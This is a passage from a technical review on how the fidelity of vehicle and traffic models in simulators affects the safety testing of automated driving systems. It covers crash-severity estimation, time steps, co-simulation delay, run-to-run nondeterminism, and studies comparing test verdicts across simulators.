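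The two cars in a rear-end collision need different curves. Wieberneit, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks*, explain that the frontal curve applies to the striking car and the rear-end curve to the struck one. For the centred crash, Wang's curves give these risks for each occupant:

| | Ego vehicle | Standing car |
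|---|---|---|
| Delta-v | 10.5 mph | 7.9 mph |
| Any injury | 36% | 22% |
| Moderate or worse | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Serious or worse | 0.5% | 0.1% |

These curves show how errors in the physics affect the estimated harm. With the 0.3 s brake delay from the earlier example, the ego vehicle hits the standing car at 10.7 m/s and the risk of serious injury roughly doubles, to 1.1%. The average delta-v error for Kolk and colleagues' sliding impacts, 9.6 km/h, changes the odds of serious injury in a frontal crash by a factor of 2.6, while the 2.1 km/h error for full impacts changes them by a factor of 1.24.

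The estimated injury risks for mild crashes are probably too high, because Wang's data include only crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing and so leave out most minor ones. This selection is why the frontal curve gives an 18% chance of injury at a delta-v of zero. The data also omit occupants of cars more than ten years old and many cases with missing values.

Most delta-v values in such data are reconstructions. Compared with values from the cars' recorders, they tend to be too high below 16 km/h and too low above it. The curves are therefore better for comparing two versions of an ADS in similar crashes than for predicting the number of injuries.

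Delta-v also leaves out some causes of injury. Smit and colleagues note that a frontal crash with a small overlap can cause more severe injuries at a lower delta-v, because the other car pushes further into the passenger compartment. The car's delta-v is almost irrelevant to a pedestrian's injuries, and injury-risk curves for car occupants do not apply to pedestrians. A 1,500 kg car that hits an 80 kg person at 7.5 m/s slows by only about 0.4 m/s, while the person's speed changes by about 7 m/s.

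### Why many tests stop at first contact

Fu and colleagues observe that existing ADS testing tools usually end a round at the first violation. Stopping there is sensible if any contact means failure, because later events cannot change the verdict. It also saves computing time and avoids the least certain part of the physics. After a real crash, sensors may be broken or out of position, and few simulators model this.

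Large-scale traffic simulators often cannot continue after a collision. Astarita and Giofré point out that these programs move vehicles so as to avoid crashes and do not simulate crashes, so the two researchers had to add simulated driver errors and a separate crash calculation.

Stopping early hides differences in severity. The ego vehicle fails the braking test whether it hits the standing car at 7.5 m/s on the wet road or at 18.2 m/s on ice, but the estimated risk of serious injury to its occupants rises from 0.5% to about 6%. An update that halves the impact speed without preventing the collision would appear to have no benefit.

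A tester can recover much of this information without simulating the crash. If the program records both vehicles' masses, positions, headings, velocities and yaw rates at first contact, the tester can later use an impulse model to estimate each vehicle's change in velocity (delta-v) and repeat the calculation with different impact points and restitution values.

The simulation run has to continue past the first impact if the test concerns what happens afterwards. Astarita and Giofré give the example of a light sideways hit that pushes a car into oncoming traffic, where the second crash may be much worse than the first. Whether the simulated car reaches the oncoming lane depends on the spin from the impact and on how well its tyres resist a slide, so the test needs at least a dynamic vehicle model.

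## Running several levels of detail in one simulation

A simulation often contains vehicles at several levels of detail. The ego vehicle may have tyres, suspension and delayed brakes, while the cars around it are rectangles that follow a path. Mixing levels saves computing time, but all the vehicles share one road, so an unrealistic movement by a simple car can change the result for the detailed one.

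### Why simulators mix levels

The ADS controls only the ego vehicle, so errors in that car's modelled grip or brake delay feed back into the ADS's commands. It only senses the other cars, and in ordinary traffic a simple model can put them in roughly the right place. A tester is also unlikely to know the tyre characteristics of every passing car.

Nalic, Pandurevic and colleagues, in *Design and Implementation of a Co-Simulation Framework*, link the practice of combining vehicle simulators with traffic-flow simulators to the high demand for test kilometres. In SMARTS, for example, one of the simulators that Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) review in *SceneFactory-3D*, a physics engine moves the vehicles of interest and the traffic simulator SUMO moves the rest.

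*SceneFactory-3D* gives every car the same fairly detailed model, with springs and limited tyre grip, and runs many small worlds at once on a graphics processor. In its test scenario, one of two lanes closes and five of the 12 cars have to merge. When the friction coefficient fell from 1 to 0.18, the share of vehicles that got through fell by 18%. Low grip in one lane also affected cars in the other lane, where the surface had not changed. A traffic model without tyre forces could not have reproduced the slide that starts such a disturbance.

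### Problems where the levels meet

Traffic vehicles with simple models can brake harder than the road allows. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car on the wet road, both at 20 m/s and 20 m apart, and the car ahead brakes to a stop. The ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can after a delay of 0.3 s. If the car ahead brakes at 4.9 m/s², the wet road's limit, the ego vehicle stops with 14 m to spare. If the car ahead brakes at 8.8 m/s², as if the road were dry, the ego vehicle hits it at about 6 m/s, even though the ADS behaves the same way in both cases.

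Models of driver behaviour can demand even more. Geller and colleagues use a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a common formula for following another car. Its braking term is:

a = −amax (d* / d)², with d* = s0 + vT + v Δv / (2√(amax b))

Here d is the gap, d* is the desired gap, v is the car's speed and Δv is how much faster it is than the car ahead. The settings are the greatest acceleration amax, the comfortable braking b, the standstill gap s0 and the time gap T. Suppose amax is 1.5 m/s², b is 2 m/s², s0 is 2 m and T is 1.5 s, and a car at 15 m/s cuts in 5 m ahead of one at 20 m/s. The formula then gives a braking of about 220 m/s², 25 times what the dry road allows. Geller and colleagues note that the vehicle model used with the formula may cap this value. Without a cap, a traffic car behind the ego vehicle would avoid almost any collision, so an ADS that cuts in dangerously could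 pass the test.

If a script fixes the standing car's position, the car behaves like a wall in a crash because it cannot move when hit. In the wet-road crash at 7.5 m/s, the ego vehicle's delta-v would be 8.3 m/s instead of 4.7 m/s, and the estimated risk of serious injury would rise from 0.5% to 1.8%. To avoid this, the simulator has to release the car from its script at first contact and give it a mass.

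The road can also differ between levels of detail. *Elevation Aware 2D/3D Co-simulation Framework for Large-scale Traffic Flow* (2025) criticises earlier links between traffic and vehicle simulators for ignoring hills. On a 5% slope, a car that a flat traffic model places 35 m ahead would be 1.75 m too high or too low unless the vehicle simulator corrects its height.

### Numerical integration and the time step

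Numerical integration turns the vehicle model's rates of change into a new state at each time step. Euler's method calculates every change from the values at the start of the step. Semi-implicit Euler, which many physics engines use, first updates the velocity and then uses the new velocity to update the position. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, one step of length Δt is:

vnew = v − (k / m) x Δt

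xnew = x + vnew Δt

Here x is the distance from the rest position. The method is stable only if

Δt < 2 √(m / k)

A 40 kg wheel on a tyre with a stiffness of 200,000 N/m therefore needs time steps shorter than about 28 ms. With longer steps, the calculated spring force pushes the wheel so far past its rest position that the next force is even larger. The table shows the motion of a wheel that starts 10 mm from its rest position.

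| Time step | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 10 mm | −10 mm | −10 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| 30 ms | 10 mm | −35 mm | 78 mm | −159 mm | 319 mm |

A stable result can still be inaccurate. With 20 ms steps, the wheel completes a bounce in 80 ms instead of the correct 89 ms. With 5 ms steps, the error is below 1%. Adding a damper of 1,500 N s/m lowers the stability limit to about 22 ms, because the program calculates the damper's force from the old velocity. With plain Euler, the bounce of an undamped spring grows at any step length, and at 10 ms it grows by 22% per step.

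The limit depends on the stiffest spring and the lightest mass in the model:

| Moving part | Mass | Stiffness | Longest stable step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car body on its four springs | 1,340 kg | 100,000 N/m | 230 ms |
| Wheel on its tyre | 40 kg | 200,000 N/m | 28 ms |
| Node in a soft-body car | 2 kg | 4,000,000 N/m | 1.4 ms |

A point mass has no spring, so a step of 100 ms is stable, but it can still be inaccurate. In the wet-road stop from 20 m/s, semi-implicit Euler with this step makes the stopping distance a metre too short. Updating the position with the average of the old and new speeds removes this error when the braking is constant.

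Simulating wheel spin can require even shorter time steps than simulating suspension. In *SceneFactory-3D*, the tyre's braking or driving force depends strongly on the difference between wheel speed and road speed. For the front wheel in the earlier braking example, a simple explicit method would need steps below about 0.6 ms at 2 m/s. The simulator can use steps of about 4 ms because it instead solves for the wheel speed at the end of the step, much as Ge and colleagues do for sideways velocity.

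A simulator can run some parts at longer time steps than others. CARLA divides each main step into physics substeps, by default at most ten of up to 0.01 s each, which limits the main step to 0.1 s. In CARLA's own tests, the car's speed stayed the same for different main steps but began to deviate when the substep exceeded 0.01 s. *SceneFactory-3D* updates its physics 240 times per second and its commands 60 times per second, and slower controllers hold their last command.

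If the simulator updates the ego vehicle every 1 ms and the traffic every 100 ms, a traffic car at 20 m/s stands still for 99 of the ego vehicle's steps and then jumps 2 m. If it jumped into the ego vehicle, the physics engine would detect a deep overlap and might throw the cars apart. The simulator can avoid this by moving the traffic car a little at each 1 ms step.

### Changing level during a run

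Some simulators change a vehicle's level of detail while it is driving. CARLA's *Traffic Manager* describes a hybrid mode, off by default, in which traffic has full physics only within 50 m of the ego vehicle. Cars further away move by teleportation, with a basic limit on acceleration that keeps their speeds realistic. The tester has to label the ego vehicle "hero"; otherwise CARLA switches off the physics of all the traffic it controls.

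The 50 m radius can be too small. If the ego vehicle and an oncoming car both travel at 20 m/s, the simulator applies physics to the oncoming car for only 1.25 s before they meet. It applies no physics to a car 60 m ahead, even though the ego vehicle needs 92 m to stop from 30 m/s on the wet road.

A simulation that switches to a more detailed model needs values for state variables that the simpler model lacks. The dynamic single-track model in CommonRoad has two more state variables than the kinematic one, and the multi-body model of Althoff and colleagues has 29, including wheel speeds and suspension positions. Althoff and colleagues publish rules for converting initial states between their models, but not every tool can convert states. *Double Integrator Model*, which documents a point-like model in a CommonRoad tool, notes that the tool cannot convert this model's state to or from the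 states of the single-track models.

If the simulator switches from the kinematic to the dynamic model while the hatchback is in its 20 m/s bend, with the front wheels at 0.05 rad, the dynamic model needs an initial sideways velocity and yaw rate. A programmer could set both to zero, copy them from the kinematic motion, or calculate them for a steady bend with slipping tyres. The table assumes linear tyres and compares the resulting positions with those from the steady-bend method.

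| Starting values | Sideways velocity | Yaw rate | Sideways acceleration at the switch | Position after 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 m/s | 0°/s | 4.6 m/s² | 0.3 m further out |
| Kinematic | 0.64 m/s | 19.7°/s | 0 m/s² | 0.2 m further in |
| Steady bend | −0.17 m/s | 17.4°/s | 6.1 m/s² | – |

Just before the switch, the acceleration was 6.9 m/s², so all three methods produce a jump. With the kinematic values, the car briefly has no sideways grip, because they describe wheels that do not slip, and a tyre without slip produces no sideways force. The steady-bend values avoid this, but they change the car's direction of travel instantly by 2.3°. Switching on a straight road at a constant speed avoids the problem, because the sideways velocity and yaw rate are then zero in both models. The program still has to convert the position from the rear axle to the centre of mass, the mismatch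 discussed in Feri's forum thread.

A multi-body model also needs starting values for the suspension and wheels. If the springs start unloaded, the tyres carry no weight and have no grip, and the body drops towards a resting position 13 cm lower. Wheel speeds should match the car's speed. In *Multi-Body Vehicle Model*, Steeb, an engineer at Bosch, reported that CommonRoad's code calculated wheel speeds incorrectly in the background below 0.1 m/s, where it uses the kinematic model. At the switch to the multi-body model, the tyres therefore had extreme slip and almost no driving force, so a car starting from rest stopped accelerating and often slowed down. Steeb suggested calculating wheel speeds as if the wheels were rolling without slip, and resetting all the variables missing from the kinematic model at the switch.

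Switching to a simpler model loses information. If a car is sliding sideways when the simulator switches it to a kinematic model, the slide stops instantly, so the simulator should delay the switch until the slide has ended.

### Co-simulation and delay

The levels often run in separate programs. In co-simulation, each program advances its own part of the scene and exchanges data with the others at set times. Between exchanges, it relies on the last values it received.

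If the programs exchange positions every 0.1 s, a car at 20 m/s can be 2 m from its last reported position. The receiving program can predict the car's movement by assuming constant speed, which reduces the error to about 2.5 cm even if the car is braking at the wet road's limit. Delayed commands are harder to correct. In the braking example, a delay of 0.1 s between the ADS and the brakes raises the wet-road impact speed from 7.5 to 8.7 m/s. If the sensor data also arrive 0.1 s late, the impact speed rises to 9.8 m/s. A real car has delays too, so the tester should measure the connection's delay and avoid counting it twice.

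In synchronous co-simulation, the programs wait for each other, so the delay is a fixed amount of simulated time. In asynchronous co-simulation, they keep running without waiting, and the delay depends on how busy the computer is. Waiting does not remove every delay. According to CARLA's documentation, camera images usually arrive a couple of frames late, or about 0.1 s with a step of 0.05 s.

Keeping the whole ego vehicle in one program is safer than splitting it between programs. Programs can usually exchange positions and driving commands every few hundredths of a second, but that is too slow for the forces between a wheel and the body, because holding a stiff spring's force constant for that long can make the calculation unstable.

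### The Simulated Driver-Vehicle Model

Queiroz and colleagues designed their Simulated Driver-Vehicle Model for traffic that has to react to the ADS while carrying out the tester's plan. It treats the driver and the car as one unit and doesn't simulate pedals or a steering wheel. A behaviour layer chooses a manoeuvre, such as following or cutting in. A manoeuvre layer generates many smooth paths, rejects those that collide or exceed set limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and selects the best remaining path. An execution layer moves the car along that path.

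The limits prevent the impossible stops that simple scripts allow. But they are settings, not values calculated from tyre forces, so a tester who makes the road wet should lower them as well.

The ego vehicle, a Lincoln MKZ, has a detailed dynamics model in a separate program. In one test, a simulated car cut in front of it with a planned speed 5 m/s lower than the ego vehicle's. When the cut-in started with a gap of about 2 m, the ADS braked, but the ego vehicle hit the car. With a starting gap of about 5 m and the same planned speed difference, the ADS avoided a collision.

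The traffic program runs in real time, planning three times per second and moving the cars 30 times per second. With obstacle avoidance active, it met its deadline for moving the cars 98% of the time with ten vehicles, but only 56% with 20. Late movements could disrupt the software that tracks other cars, and the ADS might then fail for a reason unrelated to driving. Queiroz and colleagues suggest reducing the update rate or using scripted vehicles for traffic that does not interact with the ego vehicle. *SDV Model*, the GeoScenario manual, also describes mixing scripted vehicles with ones that plan their own motion.

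### An agent model with standard interfaces

A traffic model written for one simulator usually does not work in another. To address this, Geller and colleagues packaged their model using two standards. The Open Simulation Interface defines the messages, such as the positions of road users, and the Functional Mock-up Interface defines how a simulator starts and advances a separate model. At each step, the simulator sends the model a description of the scene and receives the car's updated position and heading. The programs share memory to avoid copying the whole scene each time.

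The model's behaviour part calculates a desired acceleration and path curvature. A second part converts these into pedal and steering values and uses them to move a single-track vehicle model. Alternatively, the simulator can take the desired values and apply them to its own vehicle model. Using the built-in vehicle model keeps the car's motion more consistent between simulators. Using the simulator's vehicle model lets the simulator's road and collision physics act on the car, but the same desired values can then produce different motion in different simulators.

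The model ran unchanged in the simulators OpenPASS, CARLA and CarMaker. Geller and colleagues give detailed results only for OpenPASS and describe the others as qualitatively similar. The experiment shows that the model is portable, but they warn that each simulator's time stepping and dynamics can affect the exact results. In OpenPASS, 20 cars using the model crossed a busy junction without a collision, and computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of cars.

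### MultiDrive

*MultiDrive* (Kaufeld, Moller et al., 2025) runs one scenario in both CommonRoad, a two-dimensional simulator, and BeamNG, a three-dimensional one. In CommonRoad, the car moves exactly as planned. In BeamNG, a controller turns the plan into throttle and steering, and the soft-body car follows it only approximately. The next plan, 0.1 s later, starts from the car's actual state rather than its planned one.

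Across 78 scenarios, the two-dimensional runs took 14 s on average and the three-dimensional runs 182 s. The sideways difference between the two grew in tighter and longer bends. In a separate comparison of three BeamNG cars on one winding road, the shape of the road mattered more than the choice of car. Speeds stayed at about 5 m/s or below, where tyres slip little, so much of the difference probably came from the controller. The result does not show that the choice of car matters little in an emergency.

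BeamNG could not start a car in an arbitrary state, so every scenario had to begin from a standstill. Starting from a standstill avoids the problem of missing state variables, but in the braking example the ego vehicle would need a 100 m run-up to reach 20 m/s at an acceleration of 2 m/s². The ADS might also reach the test position at a slightly different speed each time.

### Why identical runs can differ

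Two runs with the same settings can end differently for several reasons. The simulated traffic may use random numbers. Programs that do not wait for each other may exchange data at different moments, and the modules of an ADS may finish in a different order, as they did in the Monza study. The order in which numbers are added can also change the result, because computers round decimal numbers. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A processor that adds forces in parallel may not always add them in the same order, and *SceneFactory-3D* describes its runs as repeatable except for such effects.

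A tiny difference can grow when software makes a yes-or-no decision. If a rounding error delays the decision to brake by one 0.1 s cycle, the ego vehicle travels another 2 m before it slows.

CARLA can repeat its physics exactly if the tester switches to synchronous mode before loading the world, uses a fixed time step, reloads the world before each run and sends commands in batches. Repeatable traffic also needs a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices, and the tester has to set it again after every reload. CARLA (2020) introduced the seed option in version 0.9.11. A newer CARLA settings file has an option for deterministic collisions, which is off by default. These settings do not make the ADS itself repeatable.

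When differences remain, the tester should repeat the scenario and report how often the ADS fails. If it fails in 10% of runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, but the chance that 30 independent runs all miss it is only 4%. If all 30 runs pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the ADS fails in fewer than about 10% of such runs, but cannot rule out rarer failures.

Repeating a fully deterministic run adds no information, so the tester should vary the friction or starting positions instead. Repetition also cannot reveal an error that every run shares, such as a friction coefficient that is too high. *SceneFactory-3D* compares two road conditions by starting both runs from the same traffic and vehicle states and checking that only the road differs. This removes much of the random variation from the comparison. The same pairing works for two vehicle models, as long as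 the tester also converts the initial state correctly between them.

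## When a more detailed model changes the test verdict

Two vehicle models rarely produce exactly the same motion, but most scenario tests use the motion only to decide whether the vehicle passes or fails. A tester choosing between models needs to know how often the choice changes that verdict, and in which scenarios.

### Agreement on the verdict

Two simulators agree on a scenario if the same rule produces the same verdict in both. If one is simpler than the other, there are four possible results.

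| Simple simulator | Detailed simulator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Agreement |
| Fail | Fail | Agreement |
| Fail | Pass | Spurious failure |
| Pass | Fail | Missed failure |

The last two labels assume that the detailed simulator is right. Whether it matches a real car is a separate question.

Simulators can give the same verdict even when the motion they compute differs a lot. On the dry road, the ego vehicle passes the braking test with or without the 0.3 s brake delay. With a friction coefficient of 0.584 and no delay, however, it stops 9 cm short of the standing car, so a model that makes the stopping distance 10 cm longer would change the pass to a fail. The collision would occur at only about 0.3 m/s and cause little damage.

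Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, found a similar split within a single simulator. They reran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each with a learned driving system. The recorded sensor data and commands differed between runs in every scenario, but the outcome stayed the same in 124 scenarios and varied in the other 96 (43.6%). In one of those 96, a car cutting in sometimes got ahead of the ego vehicle and caused a severe collision, and sometimes stayed behind it and caused a milder one. They define an outcome by the number of violations of each safety rule, so a run with one collision and a run with two count as different although both fail.

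An agreement rate also depends on which scenarios the tester samples. For example, the point-mass models with and without the brake delay give different verdicts only for friction coefficients between 0.58 and 0.70. They agree on 80% of scenarios if the tester samples the coefficient evenly from 0.3 to 0.9, but on only 40% if the range is 0.55 to 0.75.

A simulator can agree closely with a more detailed one and still be useless for finding failures. If 80 of 100 scenarios pass in the detailed simulator, a simulator that passed every scenario would agree with it 80% of the time but miss all 20 failures.

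### The arguments for cheap and for detailed models

The argument for simple models is that most scenarios stay far from the physical limits, so a more detailed model would give the same verdict, and that testers can run more scenarios in the same time with a simple model, so they are more likely to find the rare one that fails.

*Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues, provides some support for the first premise. They ran 1,000 randomly generated scenarios in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator, at 10, 20, 30 and 60 updates per second, and scored each drive from 0 to 1. In 92.5% of scenarios, the score changed by less than 0.05 from one rate to the next. Each collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so an extra collision would usually have changed it by more than that. But they varied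 only the update rate, not the vehicle model. Their scenarios were also random, whereas testers often choose scenarios for their difficulty.

The second premise depends on how much time the simpler model saves. The driving software has to run regardless of the vehicle model, so simplifying the physics may save little. Extra runs also do not help find a failure that the simpler model cannot produce, such as a skid on ice in a kinematic model.

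The argument for detailed models is convincing for failures caused by vehicle physics. Cars tend to crash when they brake hard, swerve or lose grip, and simple models are least accurate in those situations. Many failures have other causes, though. For example, an ADS that never detects the standing car will hit it at 20 m/s in every model.

This argument also assumes that more detail makes the verdict more accurate, which is true only if the data about the car are good. In the Monza comparison, for instance, removing load transfer made the simulated lap worse by one measure and slightly better by another.

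Neither argument settles the matter without evidence on how many failures a cheap simulator misses.

### SimFusion

Sorokin and colleagues built SimFusion, a program that chooses between a simple and a detailed simulator for each scenario. They tested it on two driving stacks that also run on real vehicles, Autoware Mini (a complete ADS) and FrenetiX (a motion planner).

| | Autoware Mini | FrenetiX |
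|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Emergency braking for a pedestrian; a car cutting in | Highway lane change in traffic |
| Simple simulator | A kinematic simulator supplied with the ADS | CommonRoad |
| Detailed simulator | CARLA | BeamNG |

Sorokin and colleagues first ran 592 scenarios, each in both simulators of the relevant pair. The verdicts agreed on 78.5% of the Autoware scenarios and 62.3% of the FrenetiX ones. Nearly all of these agreements were passes, and only 1.7% of the 592 scenarios, about ten, failed in both simulators. The researchers report that missed failures were much more common than spurious ones.

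They then compared four methods of searching for failures. All four used an evolutionary algorithm, which runs a group of scenarios, keeps the most dangerous ones, and combines and varies them to make the next group. The first method used only the simple simulator, and the second used only the detailed one. The third used the detailed simulator but skipped a run when a statistical model could confidently predict the result. The fourth was SimFusion. Each method had six attempts and the same amount of time, between 2.5 and 6 hours depending on the scenario. The whole study used more than 27,000 simulation runs.

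The table shows the average number of failures the detailed simulator confirmed per search, out of the average number of scenarios considered.

| Method | Emergency braking | Cut-in | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 17 of 663 | 0 of 613 | 6 of 273 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 of 360 | 129 of 320 | 16 of 70 |
| Detailed simulator with predictions | 164 of 310 | 88 of 825 | 37 of 267 |
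| SimFusion | 247 of 410 | 177 of 305 | 44 of 118 |

The first two rows are strong evidence against relying on the simple simulators in these cases. Searches with the simple simulators ran between 1.8 and 4 times as many scenarios but found far fewer confirmed failures. In the cut-in scenario, six such searches found none.

The search deliberately targets dangerous scenarios, so the percentages in this table show how effective it was at finding failures. The 247 failures in 410 scenarios do not mean that the ADS would fail 60% of the time on the road.

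### How SimFusion chooses a simulator

SimFusion trains a classifier on scenarios that ran in both simulators, each labelled by whether the two verdicts agreed. The classifier learns to predict agreement using only the scenario's settings, such as the pedestrian's walking speed.

For each new scenario, the classifier estimates the probability that the simulators will agree. If the probability is above 0.8, SimFusion runs the scenario in the simple simulator; otherwise it uses the detailed one. The emergency-braking classifier bases its estimate on the seven most similar examples. If the seven count equally, the simulators must have agreed on at least six of them for SimFusion to use the simple one.

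Predicting whether the models will agree should be easier than predicting what the ADS will do, because the classifier only has to estimate whether extra detail is likely to matter, not how close the car will come to the pedestrian.

### What the choice gains and what it misses

Averaged over the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone. Speed explains little of this difference, because in the cut-in scenario SimFusion tried slightly fewer cases than the detailed search and still found more failures. Its search must have reached the dangerous region sooner or stayed there longer.

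Some of the extra failures are probably near-duplicates. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures and counted how many groups each method found. In emergency braking, SimFusion found 94% of the groups and the detailed simulator found 60%, but SimFusion's failures were spread much less evenly among the groups. For an engineer who has to fix the causes, the additional groups are more useful than the higher number of failures.

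It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the classifier. Sorokin and colleagues tested a version that replaced it with a random choice of simulator, and SimFusion outperformed that version by 17% for Autoware and 22% for FrenetiX. On the highway, that puts the random version at about 36 failures per search, compared with 16 for the detailed simulator alone and 44 for SimFusion. Most of the highway gain therefore seems to come from simply mixing the two simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues conclude that the gains come from learning where detail helps.

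SimFusion reportedly needed 31% fewer detailed runs than the detailed-only search, but the actual savings are smaller because the count must leave out at least some of the runs that confirmed failures afterwards. Its emergency-braking searches used 1,447 detailed runs and ended with 1,481 confirmed failures, each of which needs a detailed run to confirm.

Collecting the training examples for emergency braking took another 7.4 hours. Spread over six searches, this raises the time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 s. A tester who ran only one search would need about 152 s per failure, slightly more than the 142 s needed with the detailed simulator alone. The method saves time from the second search onwards, as long as the classifier is still valid. A major update to the ADS could invalidate it by changing where the simulators agree.

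SimFusion also misses failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% of the emergency-braking scenarios and 16% of the highway scenarios failed. If the samples are representative, each emergency-braking search missed up to 34 failures while finding 247. These misses matter little to an engineer who wants examples to fix, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to treat the remaining scenarios as safe.

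### Two cautions about the SimFusion results

The Autoware results cannot show how much the vehicle physics matters, because the two simulators also gave the ADS different sensor input. CARLA supplied simulated lidar data and moved the car as a rigid body, while the simple simulator supplied the true positions of obstacles and used a kinematic model. If the ADS takes 0.3 s longer to recognise a pedestrian in lidar data, a car at 20 m/s travels 6 m further before it brakes. Brakes that respond 0.3 s later would add the same 6 m, so the cause cannot be determined from the verdict.

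A tester could separate the effects of sensing and physics by adding two more combinations, true positions with detailed physics and lidar with simple physics. If the verdict changes only when the physics changes, the vehicle model caused the change. The FrenetiX results are closer to a comparison of physics because FrenetiX only plans the motion, but BeamNG needs a controller to follow the plan, and that controller could cause some of the failures.

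The detailed simulator, CARLA, may also have been less accurate than it can be. Sorokin and colleagues ran it with mostly default settings but a time step of 0.15 s, and the default physics substeps cover at most 0.1 s.

The other caution concerns a footnote that gives the simple simulators' precision (the share of reported failures that were genuine) and recall (the share of genuine failures that were reported). These figures imply agreement of about 62% for Autoware and 78% for FrenetiX, the reverse of the published rates. Swapping the Autoware and FrenetiX labels would fix that, but the figures would still imply more spurious failures than missed ones, which contradicts the main text. They are therefore too inconsistent with the rest of the paper to use. The confirmed failures and the reruns of passed scenarios do not depend on these figures and are better evidence that simple simulators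 miss failures.

### Disagreement in other studies

Test verdicts also often differ between two detailed simulators. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a deliberately simple scene with a straight road, one car and one pedestrian. A scenario counted as a violation if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system had failed to detect them. A search in each simulator produced 400 dangerous scenarios, which they then repeated in the other simulator.

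| Scenarios found in | Violations there | Still violations in the other simulator | Same verdict in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 211 of 400 (53%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 376 of 400 (94%) |

The same two simulators therefore agreed on about half the scenarios or nearly all of them, depending on which simulator was used to select the scenarios. An agreement rate means little unless the tester also reports how the scenarios were selected.

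Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 45 did so because the system detected the pedestrian. In the other 106, the car and pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. The warning system does not brake, so it cannot have caused this change. The tyre model matters little when a car drives straight ahead, so a difference in timing is a more likely explanation than a difference in grip. If the pedestrian reaches the car's path 0.2 s later, a car travelling at 20 m/s will be 4 m further along.

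In both simulators, the system failed in every scenario where the car drove at 72 km/h or more. Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators, and a conclusion that holds across simulators is more credible than one that doesn't.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, build this idea into the search for failures. They tested three lane-keeping systems in the simulators Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG. On one 70 m road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in the other two. They call a failure valid if it occurs in all three simulators. When the search used a single simulator, 47% of the failures it found were valid. When it ran every scenario in two simulators and favoured those that failed in both, 70% were valid.

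An earlier method runs a separate search in each of two simulators and then combines the results. It reached 65% in the same comparison. *Two is Better Than One*, the 2023 paper that introduced the method, reports that the two simulators together predicted failures in a third, a digital twin of the vehicle, better than either did alone.

Requiring simulators to agree is a good way to remove failures caused by a quirk of one simulator, but it can also remove genuine ones. Suppose a tester runs the wet bend in two kinematic simulators and one with realistic tyres. Only the last can show the car sliding wide, so a rule that counts a failure only when it appears in all three would discard the one correct result. The method suits simulators with similar capabilities, as Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco assume, but not comparisons between different levels of vehicle model.

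Some disagreement between simulators may just be variation between reruns, which differs widely across studies. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found changed outcomes in only 3 of 1,000 MetaDrive scenarios, compared with 43.6% of scenarios in CARLA, though the driving systems were different. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports inconsistent results in 1% to 5% of lane-keeping tests in BeamNG. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that CARLA's repeated runs diverge more when there are collisions or the computer is heavily loaded. Testers should therefore rerun a scenario several times with each vehicle model before attributing a changed verdict to the model.

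### A rule for choosing a level

The evidence supports choosing the level of model detail for each scenario rather than once for the whole test programme. The choice depends on the manoeuvre, the margin and the purpose of the test.

The manoeuvre determines which effects the model must be able to produce. The table gives a reasonable starting point, based on the model limits described earlier.

| Manoeuvre | Start with | Add detail if |
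|---|---|---|
| Braking or following on a straight road | Point mass with brake delay | The wheels may lock or have different grip |
| Parking and slow turns | Kinematic single-track | A wheel climbs a kerb |
| Bends that use less than half the grip | Kinematic single-track with steering delay | Another vehicle is very close |
| Emergency swerves and slippery bends | Dynamic single-track with tyres that can slide | The vehicle is tall or softly sprung |
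| Uneven grip, or a vehicle that may tip over | Multi-body | A tyre or the body changes shape |
| Flat tyres and crash damage | Soft-body | – |

The margin is the difference between the simple model's result and the pass/fail threshold. The verdict can be trusted if the margin is larger than the error the simple model could plausibly have made in the direction that would change the verdict.

On the dry road, the point mass stops with 12.3 m to spare. A 0.3 s brake delay would reduce this margin by 6 m. A 5% downhill slope and a friction coefficient of 0.85 instead of 0.9 would together reduce it by another 2.8 m. That still leaves 3.5 m, so a more detailed model is unlikely to change the verdict from pass to fail.

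With a friction coefficient of 0.6, the margin is only 1 m, less than the delay alone would use up, so this scenario needs a more detailed model. On the wet road, the point mass already hits the standing car. The delay and the slope could only make this worse, and air drag is far too weak to prevent the collision, so a more detailed model would not change the verdict.

A model can be made more detailed without using a bigger simulator. Adding the 0.3 s delay to the point mass takes one line of arithmetic and corrects every verdict that the delay changes. A multi-body model with instant brakes would be slower and would still get these scenarios wrong. SimFusion can only choose between two complete simulators, so it cannot make such a simple correction.

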